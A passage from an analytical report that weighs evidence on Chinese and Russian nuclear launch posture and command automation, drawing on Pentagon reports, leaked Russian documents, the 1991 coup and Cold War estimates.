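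Outsiders use the report anyway, because they often have nothing else. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Matt Korda (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists calls the Pentagon's report a valuable source of new information. Even people who reject the Pentagon's interpretation use its numbers. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) disputes the common view in Washington that China is sprinting towards parity with the United States, and argues that Chinese leaders have always based the size of their force on who they thought their main adversary was, but still cites the Pentagon's forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

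That article appeared on 1 December 2026, and the 2026 edition of the Pentagon report does not seem to have come out by then. The last two editions appeared on 18 December 2024 and 23 December 2025, so the next may be only a few weeks away.

### The edition of December 2025

The latest edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), mostly covers 2024. Its main judgment on launch posture is that China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" an early-warning counterstrike capability in 2024, and will likely keep refining it and training for it through the decade. This judgment is about a capability China is still acquiring, and does not establish that Chinese leaders have decided to use it.

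China probably expanded its warning network in 2024 and early 2025 by launching two more satellites with "likely" infrared sensors. These satellites can "reportedly" detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Korda notes that the department had never published such details before. "Reportedly" is an odd word for a department with its own intelligence agencies, because it usually means that the writer is repeating someone else's claim without vouching for it. The edition does not identify the source.

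It is also unclear whether the three to four minutes start at launch or at detection. This makes little difference for a missile from the American mainland, which takes about 30 minutes to reach China and would leave the command centre roughly 25 minutes either way. A missile from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave only about ten.

China's large ground radars "probably can corroborate" the satellites' alerts. Korda compares this with American and Russian practice, in which two different kinds of sensor must agree before anyone authorises retaliation. Waiting for the second sensor would use up most of the available time. A radar might first detect a warhead about 3,400 kilometres away, a distance the warhead would cover in eight or nine minutes at six or seven kilometres a second. A leader who insisted on radar confirmation would have around ten minutes to decide and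 launch the missiles, or somewhat longer if the target lay far behind the radar.

The edition also states that China has "likely loaded more than 100" silos in the three new fields with DF-31-class missiles, whereas the previous year's mentioned "at least some" missiles there. It adds that these missiles are "very likely" meant to support an early-warning counterstrike, so the department is more confident about their purpose than about their presence. Korda's team monitors the fields in commercial images and has not found enough evidence to corroborate the figure, though he acknowledges that it may come from agents or intercepted signals.

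If the figure is right, about two-thirds of the roughly 320 silos may still have been empty. China could be filling them gradually, or it could be moving a small number of missiles among them, as Lewis suspected. Only later counts could show which explanation is correct.

The last piece of evidence is an exercise in December 2024, when China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into the west of the country. The department treats this as a sign that China can rapidly launch several missiles from silos, "as required" for an early-warning counterstrike. The disclosure is useful because there had been very little public reporting of the launches. But a country that planned to absorb an attack first would also want to fire its surviving missiles quickly, before a second wave arrived. The interval between launches also doesn't show how long the crews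 had been preparing, or how soon after a warning they could have fired the first missile.

### Fast warning and automatic launch

The edition does not describe a machine that decides on a nuclear strike or launches one without a person, and its section on nuclear forces does not mention artificial intelligence. The section comes closest to saying who decides when it states that warning data would probably enable "a command authority" to launch before the incoming warheads explode. This implies that somebody gives an order, but it does not identify that person or show whether any subordinate is authorized in advance to give one.

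In a passage on arms control, the Pentagon mentions that China has affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It lists this as the one exception to China's reluctance to discuss reducing nuclear risks. This is a diplomatic position, and the Pentagon does not assess whether China's equipment conforms to it.

The edition discusses military AI at length in other chapters. The PLA wants AI to sift large amounts of data so that joint force commanders can find weak points in the American military and act on them quickly. It is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its war games. In 2024 it invested in AI for drones, reconnaissance, cyber operations, propaganda and "decision-making assistance". The department does not connect any of these projects to nuclear command.

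The ability to raise the alarm within four minutes is some evidence of automated sensing and assessment, but not of automatic launch. Software probably does much of the work of turning an infrared signal into an alert that quickly. If anything, fast warning makes automatic launch less necessary, because each minute the sensors save gives a leader another minute to think. A country that learned of an attack ten minutes later would have a stronger reason to remove people from the launch decision.

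The department's silence about automatic launch is only weak evidence that China has no automatic launch system. The department would have had an obvious reason to tell Congress about one, but it could have done so in the classified version of its report, and American intelligence could have missed the system.

Some news coverage also made the report's findings sound more definite than they were. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China was changing its nuclear doctrine in a way that made a direct strike on American soil more likely, whereas the department had written of probable progress towards a capability. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) had reported that China was "shifting to" a launch-on-warning posture. A reader of only these two articles would think that China had changed its doctrine twice, or had nearly finished changing it. Logan and Saunders found in 2025 that China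 did not appear to have changed its posture.

### Warhead counts since 2020

The Pentagon first gave a specific number for China's warheads in September 2020. The official presenting that year's report put the stockpile in the "low 200s" and expected it to at least double within a decade, according to a briefing transcript republished by Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College (Erickson 2020). Each later edition has changed the count, the forecast or both.

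| Edition | Warheads counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| 2021 | None announced | Up to about 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued |
| 2023 | More than 500, as of May 2023 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600, as of mid-2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s, through 2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

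Only the 2020 forecast has been properly tested, and it was much too low. The department's later figures show that China doubled its stockpile within about two years. The U.S. Air Force's *China Military Power Report Details Advances, Goals in 2020* quotes an official who acknowledged in 2021 that China was exceeding both the pace and the size of the previous year's projection. The forecast of "at least double" was not strictly wrong, since it set only a minimum, but it gave readers a poor idea of the growth to come.

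*The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) concludes that the reports have a bad record because they underestimate China's growth. It quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". The more usual complaint is that the Pentagon exaggerates. The early forecast supports Schneider, but it is too early to test the forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2035. China had warheads in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and would need to add about 65 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, which is slower than its growth in the preceding years.

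A one-year difference in the dates in the middle column considerably changes the apparent rate of growth. The figure of more than 400 describes 2021 according to Rappler (2023) but 2022 according to the Arms Control Association's *China Continues Nuclear Buildup* (2023). Several counts are also minimums, so "more than 400" followed by "more than 500" could mean an increase of 20, 100 or 180.

These problems affect the most reassuring finding of 2025, that China's warhead production had slowed. The 2023 and 2024 counts ran to the middle of the year they were published, but the latest stops at the end of 2024, only about six months after the previous one. Schneider complains that the department did not update its estimate for 2025. The slowdown may be real, since the department states it directly and may have other evidence. But the last two published counts would look much the same if China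 had paused production for a few months.

Officials have also varied their terms, writing about a "stockpile", "deliverable" warheads and "operational" warheads. Most Chinese warheads are probably not mounted on missiles, though the word "operational" might suggest that they are.

The reports' record has a good defence. In 2020 the Pentagon's count was lower than outside estimates, and it was politically inconvenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* noted that the count could weaken the Trump administration's case that China had to join arms control talks, and that it contradicted hawks who believed China had many more than 300 warheads. The federation calculated that the forecast doubling of the stockpile would still leave China with fewer than 500. If the Pentagon is right, China passed 500 by May 2023, so outsiders who relied on the forecast were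 also wrong.

The Pentagon's findings on silos have held up best. After outside researchers had revealed the new fields, the 2023 edition stated that China had probably completed them in 2022, with at least 300 silos (Breaking Defense, 2023). Anyone with the right images can count the sites and get a similar total, so the outside counts corroborate the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues' warhead total is also close to the Pentagon's, but this agreement is weaker evidence because nobody outside government can count warheads, and private estimates draw partly on official ones.

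### The parasitic satellite

The clearest failure in the series was the story of a "parasitic" anti-satellite weapon, which the 2003 and 2004 editions repeated and Kulacki traced to a Chinese enthusiast's website. Although the story did not concern nuclear weapons, it is useful here because the department, unusually, mentioned its source, so outsiders could check it.

The source was a Hong Kong newspaper article of January 2001, which a US government monitoring service had translated. In *A Military Intelligence Failure?*, Kulacki and Wright (2004) found more than 70 versions of the story on Chinese websites. The earliest dated from October 2000, and all the others appeared to come from it or from its author. The newspaper had tidied up the language but kept the order and copied several passages character for character. The newspaper had been sold in 1999 and then became a tabloid.

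The story seemed more credible each time somebody repeated it. *China Eyes Anti-Satellite System* (Ho, 2000, evidently a misprint for 2001) repeated the newspaper's version, which cited unnamed "Chinese sources" and named a state research institute as the builder. A real event may have made the story more believable. In 2000 a small British satellite that could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft was launched on the same rocket as a Chinese one, and some journalists credited the Chinese satellite with the British one's manoeuvres.

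The Pentagon's 2003 edition stated that the claim "cannot be confirmed", and its 2004 edition that it was still "being evaluated". But the 2004 edition also added that China had tested the device on the ground and would soon test it in space. It cited no other source in its whole section on space. A member of Congress could reasonably have assumed that the department would not print the story two years in a row unless it thought there was some truth to it.

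The 2005 edition dropped the parasitic satellite but stated, without evidence, that China "plans to field" antisatellite systems. Kulacki and Wright (2005), in *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China*, suspected that this claim came from the air force intelligence report that had mistranslated "should" as "will". They took no position on whether China was developing such weapons. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The general claim had been right, or became right within two years, even though the only source outsiders could trace was worthless.

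The University of Maryland's *Engage China, Engage the World* states as fact that the Pentagon "never actually looked into the assertion", which Kulacki and Wright had raised only as a possibility. The department might also have investigated the story and believed it, or doubted it and printed it anyway.

The case shows that the department has printed a claim it could not confirm, and that its hedge did not mean anyone had successfully checked the story. It does not show that the unsourced sentences in today's reports are equally unreliable. The department could name a newspaper because the information was public, and it may have turned to a newspaper because it had nothing better. A statement about loaded silos cites no source, probably because the source is secret, and secret sources fail in different ways from newspapers.

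### Budgets, presidents and a thinner report

Congress, the report's main reader, also decides the Pentagon's budget. Nghien Cuu Bien Dong, a Vietnamese website on the South China Sea, suggests that the department may stress Chinese advances to strengthen its case for more money. The last two editions fit this explanation, since they came out in December, shortly before a new round of budget requests. But the early editions appeared between May and July, and Congress would require a report whatever the month. The motive probably affects emphasis more than numbers, since a department inventing figures to win money would be unlikely to announce that China's warhead production had slowed.

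Changes of president have a more visible effect on the reports. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023), a fact sheet, calls China the department's "top pacing challenge", and the announcement of the 2024 edition repeats the phrase. In the preface to the 2025 edition, written under President Trump, the department describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years and promises not to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported both the change of language and the slower production of warheads. Breaking Defense (2025) led with the report's warning that China's build-up has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable".

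The nuclear judgments changed much less than the preface. The forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 dates from the Biden administration, and Trump's Pentagon kept it. This suggests that political appointees influence the framing more than the estimates, though outsiders cannot see what anyone removed from the draft.

The new format may cause readers to make more mistakes than the new tone does. The 2024 edition had 182 pages, and the 2025 edition has about 100. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the new edition focuses on recent developments and no longer repeats earlier analysis. As a result, Korda notes, it omits China's ballistic missile submarines and several types of land-based missile. He attributes this to a lack of new information, not to a change in the Pentagon's assessments. The 2025 edition's maps of missile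 bases date from April 2024.

Someone reading only this edition might conclude that China had no missile submarines, or that the Pentagon had stopped worrying about them. Korda advises analysts to read several years' reports together. Even then, omissions are hard to interpret. The forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 last appeared in the 2022 edition, and the reports were still long and repetitive when it was dropped. That makes it slightly more likely that the department had lost confidence in the figure, but the department has not explained the omission.

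### Water and silo lids

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and that silos in western China had lids that would prevent missiles from launching effectively. It cited unnamed people familiar with American intelligence assessments. By contrast, the Pentagon had described the silo fields as probably complete less than three months earlier.

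Nearly two years later, the Pentagon confirmed part of this in its 2025 report, which lists "malfunctioning lids installed on missile silos" among the observed results of corruption in procurement. The report does not state how many lids failed, at which sites, or whether China has repaired them. It is not independent confirmation, since the journalists' sources and the Pentagon were probably relying on the same intelligence.

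The edition does not mention the water. The new fields are for solid-fuel missiles, which have no tanks to fill, so the story could be literally true only of older liquid-fuel types such as the DF-5. The story may also have begun as a misunderstanding. The Chinese verb *zhushui*, "to inject water", is a common expression for padding or faking something. An informant who used it might have meant only that the missiles were substandard.

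Reports of faulty silo lids are compatible with reports of 100 loaded silos, because a silo can hold a missile that it cannot launch. The December 2024 exercise doesn't show whether the silo fields work, because those missiles were launched from a training centre. A stuck lid could matter more than a slow computer for a country that wants to fire before incoming warheads land.

The same edition reports that in March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised poor equipment and false reports made to the commission's own leaders. If Chinese units were exaggerating their readiness to Beijing, any American intercepts of those messages could have contained the same exaggerations.

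## Leaked, hacked and investigative documents

Internal documents have a great advantage over official statements because they aren't written to impress foreign governments. A supply officer, for example, is unlikely to order cable for a bunker that doesn't exist. Belyakov's 1985 complaint about the missing automatic trigger is strong evidence for the same reason. But an internal document may still be written to mislead its intended reader. Contractors may exaggerate their progress to get paid, so a stolen report can be authentic but untrue.

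More can go wrong before the public sees a document. Somebody may forge a document or change a few lines in a real one. A hacker may release only the pages that suit a cause. Journalists may not notice that a file is unsigned or that new rules have since replaced it.

Leaks have so far revealed very little about nuclear automation. The three best-known cases concern nuclear thresholds, construction at missile bases and equipment for paratroopers, and none shows whether a person or a machine would order a launch.

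### How to check a hacked archive

IStories' *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry* (2025) illustrates the checks well, though it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It is based on more than 100 gigabytes of documents and correspondence from Mikord, a Kazan company that helped develop Russia's military register.

The first thing to check is who has held the files. Hackers took the Mikord archive and gave it to a human rights project, which passed it to the journalists. Anyone along the way could have removed or altered something.

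An analyst next compares the document's layout, numbering, stamps and signatures with those of documents known to come from the same office. A mismatch is good evidence of forgery, but a match is weaker evidence of authenticity, because a forger can copy a real template. A missing signature or date may mean the file is only a draft.

The analyst then looks for contradictions between files. A large archive is hard to invent because names, dates and payments would have to be consistent across thousands of messages. Inserting one false page into a real archive is much easier, so the size of a leak is only weak evidence that its most sensational page is authentic.

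Outside corroboration is usually the most valuable check. IStories interviewed Mikord's employees and government supervisors and had two independent technical experts analyse the data. According to The Record's *Hackers reportedly breach developer involved in Russian military database*, Mikord's director admitted the hack, while the Defence Ministry called reports of a breach untrue. The director's admission is more believable than the ministry's denial because it embarrassed him, but he confirmed only that somebody had broken in.

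Finally, the analyst asks who gains from the leak. A leaker with a cause may still release genuine documents, but knowing the cause helps the analyst guess which ones the leaker would hold back.

A document can pass every check and still describe something that never worked. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) uses leaked Mikord files to describe an AI assistant that Russia's security service wanted for searching media reports and closed databases. The contractor failed to deliver a working system, but an analyst who had only the plans might have concluded that the service had one. A leaked design for an automatic launch trigger would carry the same risk, as Surikov's rejected trigger shows.

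### The nuclear thresholds of 2008 to 2014

On 28 February 2024 the Financial Times reported on 29 secret Russian military files. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Nuclear Strike Threshold Lower Than Publicly Stated* (2024), the files set a lower threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons than Russia had made public, with an enemy landing on Russian territory among the criteria. The Spectator's *Putin’s nuclear doctrine has been revealed* (2024) dates the files to 2008–2014 and describes scenarios for war games with simulated nuclear strikes.

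The age of the files weakens the contrast with public policy. The War Zone's *Russia's Low Threshold For Nuclear Weapons Use Detailed In New Report* quotes Podvig, who points out that in 2008 Russia's published doctrine allowed nuclear use in situations "critical to the national security of Russia". In 2010 Russia narrowed this to a threat to the state's existence. A file from 2009 with a low threshold may therefore have matched the public doctrine of its day. The Moscow Times compares the files with a policy that Putin approved in 2020, six years after the newest of them, and Russia adopted another policy in 2024. Showing that the secret threshold was lower than the public one requires comparing each file with the doctrine in force when it was written.

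Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, commented on the files for the newspaper. In RUSI's *Leaked Russian military files reveal criteria for nuclear strike* (2024), he explains that the material was for training units to keep a nuclear option available during a war. He does not regard it as a rulebook for using the weapons, and calls their use "a political decision". War games are also a poor guide to how readily leaders would use nuclear weapons, because officers who want to practise a nuclear strike need a scenario that calls for one.

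The thresholds are criteria for when Russia might use nuclear weapons, and a force operated entirely by hand could have the same ones. Nothing in the published accounts supports reading them as settings on a machine that fires when some number is exceeded.

### Two million procurement documents

The largest leak came from Russian officials' carelessness. In May 2025 the Danish outlet Danwatch and Germany's Der Spiegel published an investigation based on more than two million documents about Russian military contracts. Meduza's *Behind closed blast doors* (2025) explains how the journalists obtained them. Russia tightened its rules on military procurement records in December 2020, and the Defence Ministry created a restricted database around the same time, but officials at military construction companies kept putting secret papers in the older public databases. When the authorities restricted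 access to these too, the journalists got in through servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. They found the blueprints of the nuclear sites in the summer of 2024.

These documents have better provenance than most leaks, because officials filed them to get walls and pipes built, and no hacker or informant selected them. The journalists also had satellite images of buildings near Yasny, in the Orenburg region, where two missile regiments are based. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach* (2025), these bases have Avangard, a hypersonic glider that carries a nuclear warhead. Der Spiegel raised the possibility that Moscow welcomes some openness about its weapons, but Russia seems very unlikely to have released the blueprints on purpose. Experts told Danwatch that the details made the bases easier to attack, and changing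 the buildings would be expensive.

The documents are strong evidence of construction. They cover hundreds of new buildings, including command centres, and several kilometres of tunnels. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists concluded that Russia was mainly modernising old Soviet systems, with little effect on the balance between the nuclear powers.

On command automation, Meduza mentions only control rooms and "data on IT systems". A blueprint can show where the computers in a command centre go, which a satellite can't, but it doesn't show what their software does or whether an officer has to approve an order. Outsiders learned more about automation from the one sentence about two modes that Khalin published openly than from the two million documents.

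### Russian contracts for Chinese paratroopers

RUSI's *How Russia is Helping China Prepare to Seize Taiwan* (September 2025), by Oleksandr Danylyuk and Watling, analyses about 800 pages of contracts and related papers that a hacking group called Black Moon obtained. The papers describe a Russian agreement to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. Danylyuk and Watling date the agreement to 2023, but the Associated Press' *Russia Is Helping China to Prepare for a Potential Invasion of Taiwan* (2025) cites a September 2024 document that dates an initial agreement to April 2021.

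RUSI considers the papers apparently genuine and reports that some details were independently verified, but warns that somebody may have altered or omitted parts. The Associated Press, which saw some of the papers, could not verify them. It found what looked like drafts among the completed papers, and no direct evidence from the Chinese side that Beijing had paid or received anything. Black Moon describes itself as opposed to governments with aggressive foreign policies, so it had a reason to release papers that made both countries look threatening. The documents do not mention Taiwan, and Danylyuk and Watling inferred the purpose from the equipment.

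The command systems in the contracts are for paratroopers only. Russia was to supply several command vehicles, and all the armoured vehicles were to carry Chinese communication and command equipment. The closest reference to automation is to the business of three Russian suppliers, which are described as makers of "automatic control and communication systems". This is probably another loose translation of the Russian for "automated control systems". RUSI reports nothing about nuclear weapons or about the missile warning system that Putin said in 2019 Russia was helping China to build.

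### Two smaller leaks closer to nuclear command

In 2026 Ukrainian hackers and InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group, released papers on software for developing and testing Russia's strategic nuclear forces. They had obtained the material by 2024, passed it to Ukraine's armed forces and published part of it once it was no longer useful for operations, according to Militarnyi's *InformNapalm*. The papers include a project called Polus-24 for interim tests of "early warning system modules". dev.ua's *Ukrainian cyber experts received documents on the development and testing* adds that the papers show who ordered, carried out and paid for particular pieces of work.

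This is the most relevant of the hacks, because early warning probably relies most on machines. But the people who released the papers are at war with Russia and chose what to publish. The technical specification came from a military unit that several publications link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is an odd body to order parts for missile-warning radars. The link may be wrong, or "early warning" may mean something else here, as it did in the Chinese contract for a platform that warned of cyberattacks. Even taken at face value, a test of modules shows only that engineers were working on warning equipment, not how far operators can overrule it.

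The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative outlet, obtained internal papers from the unit whose officers carry the nuclear briefcases. Russian Life's *Who Guards Russia's Nuclear Button?* (2025) summarises the Center's findings. The papers, which include duty rosters, travel orders and personnel questionnaires, are good evidence that people staff this part of the system around the clock. Senior officials were never meant to operate the terminal alone.

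The article also describes the launch chain. Warning sensors send a "missile attack" signal, which switches the Kazbek command network from standby to combat mode. The president then consults the other two briefcase holders and authorises a strike, which both must confirm. This is a third version of the rule, since Ryabikhin says a launch needs codes from any two of the three briefcases, and Kristensen and colleagues say it needs the president and one other holder. The leaked rosters and travel orders are unlikely to contain the rules for launch codes, so this part of the article probably came from another source, and its appearance beside leaked papers is not a good reason to prefer the newest version.

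### The briefcase at Foros, August 1991

Criminal investigators can question everyone involved in an event and compare their answers. Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, who prosecuted the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, devoted a chapter of their book to Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. Tsypkin (2004) translated much of the chapter in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*.

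Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea with nine General Staff officers, three of whom were on watch at any time. At 16:32 on 18 August, their equipment signalled that all communications were down. The KGB, which ran the president's telephone lines, had cut them. One radio telephone still reached a nearby government exchange, but the exchange stopped answering after 17:00. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on watch that this was how things should be and that it would last 24 hours.

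In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev headed the division that enabled the president to command the nuclear forces. His staff reported the failure that evening, and the next morning a duty officer blamed it on a rock slide. Boldyrev had by then heard about the coup on the radio and did not accept this explanation. On 19 August the General Staff ordered the officers back to Moscow, and they took the president's terminal with its memory erased.

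The witnesses disagree about how this affected the launch chain. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that oversaw the arms industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Both may have been right if Boldyrev meant the normal route through the three terminals and Maslyukov meant a reserve procedure. Tsypkin accepts Maslyukov's view. He also reports, from another source, that operators in Moscow deactivated the briefcases of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who both supported the coup.

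Tsypkin's analysis reports, citing "well-informed sources", that the heads of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to prevent the plotters from issuing commands to the nuclear forces, "and switching the strategic C3 system to a manual mode". The last phrase could mean either that the commanders switched the system to manual or that they agreed to stop the plotters from doing so. Either way, the system had a manual mode and presumably another in which machines did more. The phrase does not specify which steps changed, and it is not part of the officers' testimony.

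The testimony is better evidence about people. The officers at Foros kept trying to restore their lines, but they and their superiors accepted the KGB's interference. Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers to a launch by one faction were sound and that the weakness was political. The episode did not test Perimeter, which the translated testimony does not mention. The loss of the president's telephone met none of the conditions Yarynich described for the system.

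### The accusations against Zhang Youxia

Outsiders have no comparable inquiry into Chinese nuclear command, and the restricted 2004 textbook for missile officers seems to be the nearest thing to a leaked document on it. On 24 January 2026, China's Defence Ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with a briefing for senior officers that morning, then reported that he was accused of leaking information about China's nuclear-weapons programme to the United States and of taking bribes. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 1/27/26* (2026) reprints the opening of the story.

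This report fails the provenance check because no document is available to examine. Officials made an accusation at a briefing, and people who knew about the briefing described it to journalists. Even if everyone in this chain was accurate, the report establishes only what the officers heard, not what Zhang did. Sinocism's *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli case* makes this point and adds that a spying charge would be useful inside the party because it would make Zhang look worse than a corruption charge alone.

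Mansoori (2026), in *What's Behind Xi Jinping's Purges?*, calls the accusation highly controversial and suggests that it may divert attention from a power struggle. Quillette (2026) reports suspicions that the party fed a false story to Western media. The evidence for these suspicions is no better than the evidence for the accusation. Wuthnow, in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, observes that the lack of credible information from Beijing has allowed many theories to circulate.

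The published charges do not mention nuclear secrets. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) listed self-serving cliques, disloyalty to the party and huge bribes. A party meeting in October confirmed the expulsion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The omission is only weak evidence that the accusation was false, because a government that had lost nuclear secrets would have good reason not to announce the loss.

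The Times of Israel's *China’s top general accused of leaking nuclear weapons secrets to US* describes the alleged leak as "key technical information" on nuclear weapons, which could mean warhead designs as easily as command software. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show who or what would launch China's missiles.

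## Mirror imaging and threat inflation in Western estimates

Analysts seldom find out whether their estimates of another country's nuclear plans were right, but the collapse of the Soviet Union gave American analysts a chance to check. Hines's thesis, the closest thing to a test of such estimates, compares American estimates of Soviet strategy between 1965 and 1985 with what Soviet officers and officials later told him. The test is rough because it relies on their memories and because Hines had spent about nine years among the analysts he was judging.

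Mirror imaging and threat inflation are recurring faults in this history. Mirror imaging means assuming that an adversary reasons, or builds its systems, as one's own side does. Threat inflation means judging an adversary more capable or aggressive than the evidence supports. Mirror imaging can also lead analysts to underestimate or overlook a real threat, for example if they assume that Soviet leaders think like American ones.

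### Errors in both directions

Most American officials and analysts understood the main points of Soviet nuclear policy. They knew that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war and doubted they would survive one, but would fight if deterrence failed. Hines found that when the Americans were wrong, they usually overstated Soviet aggressiveness. A small group, influential from about 1975 to 1985, believed that Soviet leaders were prepared to start a nuclear war and expected to win it.

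Some Western estimates understated the threat. A few analysts thought the Soviet Union had accepted parity when it was still seeking superiority. A more dangerous error was to think it unlikely to pre-empt, which means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is coming. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, considered Soviet pre-emption a remote possibility. Soviet policy did move away from it in the 1970s, and Danilevich said that the country had renounced it by 1980. But Hines concluded that the armed forces apparently never gave up the option completely and might have returned to it in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya argue that American leaders who underrated this risk might have provoked a Soviet strike in a crisis.

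Hines may be too reassuring about what Soviet planners believed. He writes that Soviet leaders had little real confidence in surviving a nuclear war. Yet Danilevich, the witness he valued most, told him on tape that planners had thought they could win by striking the Americans and then using their overall superiority. He also said that until the early 1980s they had accepted that survival was possible. The alarmists seem to have been wrong that Moscow was eager for war, but some Soviet officers did believe they could win one.

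### Fast missiles and time to decide

American observers made the error that matters most for judging automation when they took faster Soviet missile launches as preparation for a first strike. In the 1960s, Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to attach its warhead. They could not launch while an attack was on its way, so Soviet commanders could only strike first or fire whatever survived. By the mid-1970s, the newest missiles could leave about a minute after an order, which gave Soviet leaders the alternative of launching while an attack was on its way.

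The mistake arose partly because the two sides had different standards for counting a missile in its silo as destroyed, and neither had noticed. In the mid-1960s Soviet researchers set off large conventional charges near missiles in silos to simulate nuclear warheads exploding on the ground. They counted a missile as destroyed if it could not launch within the prescribed time, even if the only damage was a jammed door. An explosion a kilometre away could be enough. American planners wanted permanent damage that satellites could see, so they preferred explosions in the air. According to Hines, each side seems to have assumed that the other used the same standard as it did. Most Americans therefore did not realise how vulnerable Soviet commanders thought their silos were, and missed the defensive reason for launching quickly.

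Soviet analysts made the same mistake about American missiles. They judged American silos by Soviet tests, decided that the missiles could not survive an attack, and called them first-strike weapons for two decades. Their reasoning was faulty, but the conclusion had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya note that the American war plan consistently included an option to pre-empt.

Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, described the timing of a retaliatory-meeting strike in a 1992 interview with Hines and colleagues. In such a strike, Soviet missiles would launch while the American missiles were in flight. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider the attack confirmed until radars had established where the missiles were heading, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from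 Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the Soviet missiles were ready in 60 seconds. Korobushin said that leaders therefore had more than ten minutes to decide.

His numbers support this. Transmission and preparation together took 73 seconds, so the order could come as late as 73 seconds before impact. He also mentioned an early missile that needed 20 minutes to get ready. The table compares the two, assuming for simplicity that the order took 13 seconds to arrive in both cases.

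| | Missile ready in 20 minutes | Missile ready in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest moment for the order, before impact | 20 min 13 s | 1 min 13 s |
| Time to decide after satellite warning | 9 min 47 s | 28 min 47 s |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | None: the order is due 6 min 13 s earlier | 12 min 47 s |

With the faster missile, leaders could wait until two kinds of sensor agreed, rather than having to act on satellite data alone as they would have with the slower one. Automating transmission and launch can give leaders more time to decide if people still make the decision, though people often worry that automation will rush them.

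The real margin would have been smaller than the one in the table. Officers had to find and brief the leaders, and the missiles had to get clear of their silos before the warheads arrived. An attack from submarines near the coast would have left much less time. A faster launch also makes mistakes harder to correct. Somebody might cancel a mistaken order during a 20-minute preparation, but the newer system would launch the missiles in little more than a minute.

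There is some evidence that Soviet leaders wanted the extra time. Igor Illarionov, a general who worked for the party secretary in charge of the arms industry, told Hines that in the late 1960s Brezhnev was intent on giving the Politburo longer to discuss a launch because he wanted to avoid taking personal responsibility for ordering one.

Surikov's account complicates this defensive explanation. He told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their communications, launch systems and missiles to survive an attack. He considered the retaliatory-meeting strike a much less attractive fallback. Other testimony supports his pessimism about survival. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the missile forces' science committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after absorbing a full attack,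 while the forces' research institute estimated 10%.

Short launch times alone don't show which of the two men was right. Korobushin asked why the country would have spent billions of roubles on such a fast system if it wasn't preparing a retaliatory-meeting strike. This is a reasonable argument, because a country that strikes first chooses its own moment and has less need for a 13-second order. But a country that preferred to pre-empt would still want a fast fallback in case the enemy moved first. Korobushin may have been describing what engineers had built the system to do, and Surikov how some leaders hoped to use it.

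Neither man was an ideal witness on war plans. Surikov came from the missile industry, and Kirshin had told Hines that the missile forces did not see the most sensitive scenarios. Surikov also began by insisting that the United States planned to strike first in a crisis to limit damage to itself, then described the Soviet posture in similar terms, so he may have been mirror imaging too.

### Brezhnev in the 1972 exercise

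American analysts could not know how Soviet leaders behaved when generals asked them to practise a nuclear launch. Danilevich told Hines about one such occasion in 1972, when the General Staff showed Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the defence minister Andrei Grechko what it expected from an American first strike. The attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength.

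The exercise included three launches of real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was supposed to press the button. Danilevich, who was standing nearby, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times whether this was really only an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise between then and 1990.

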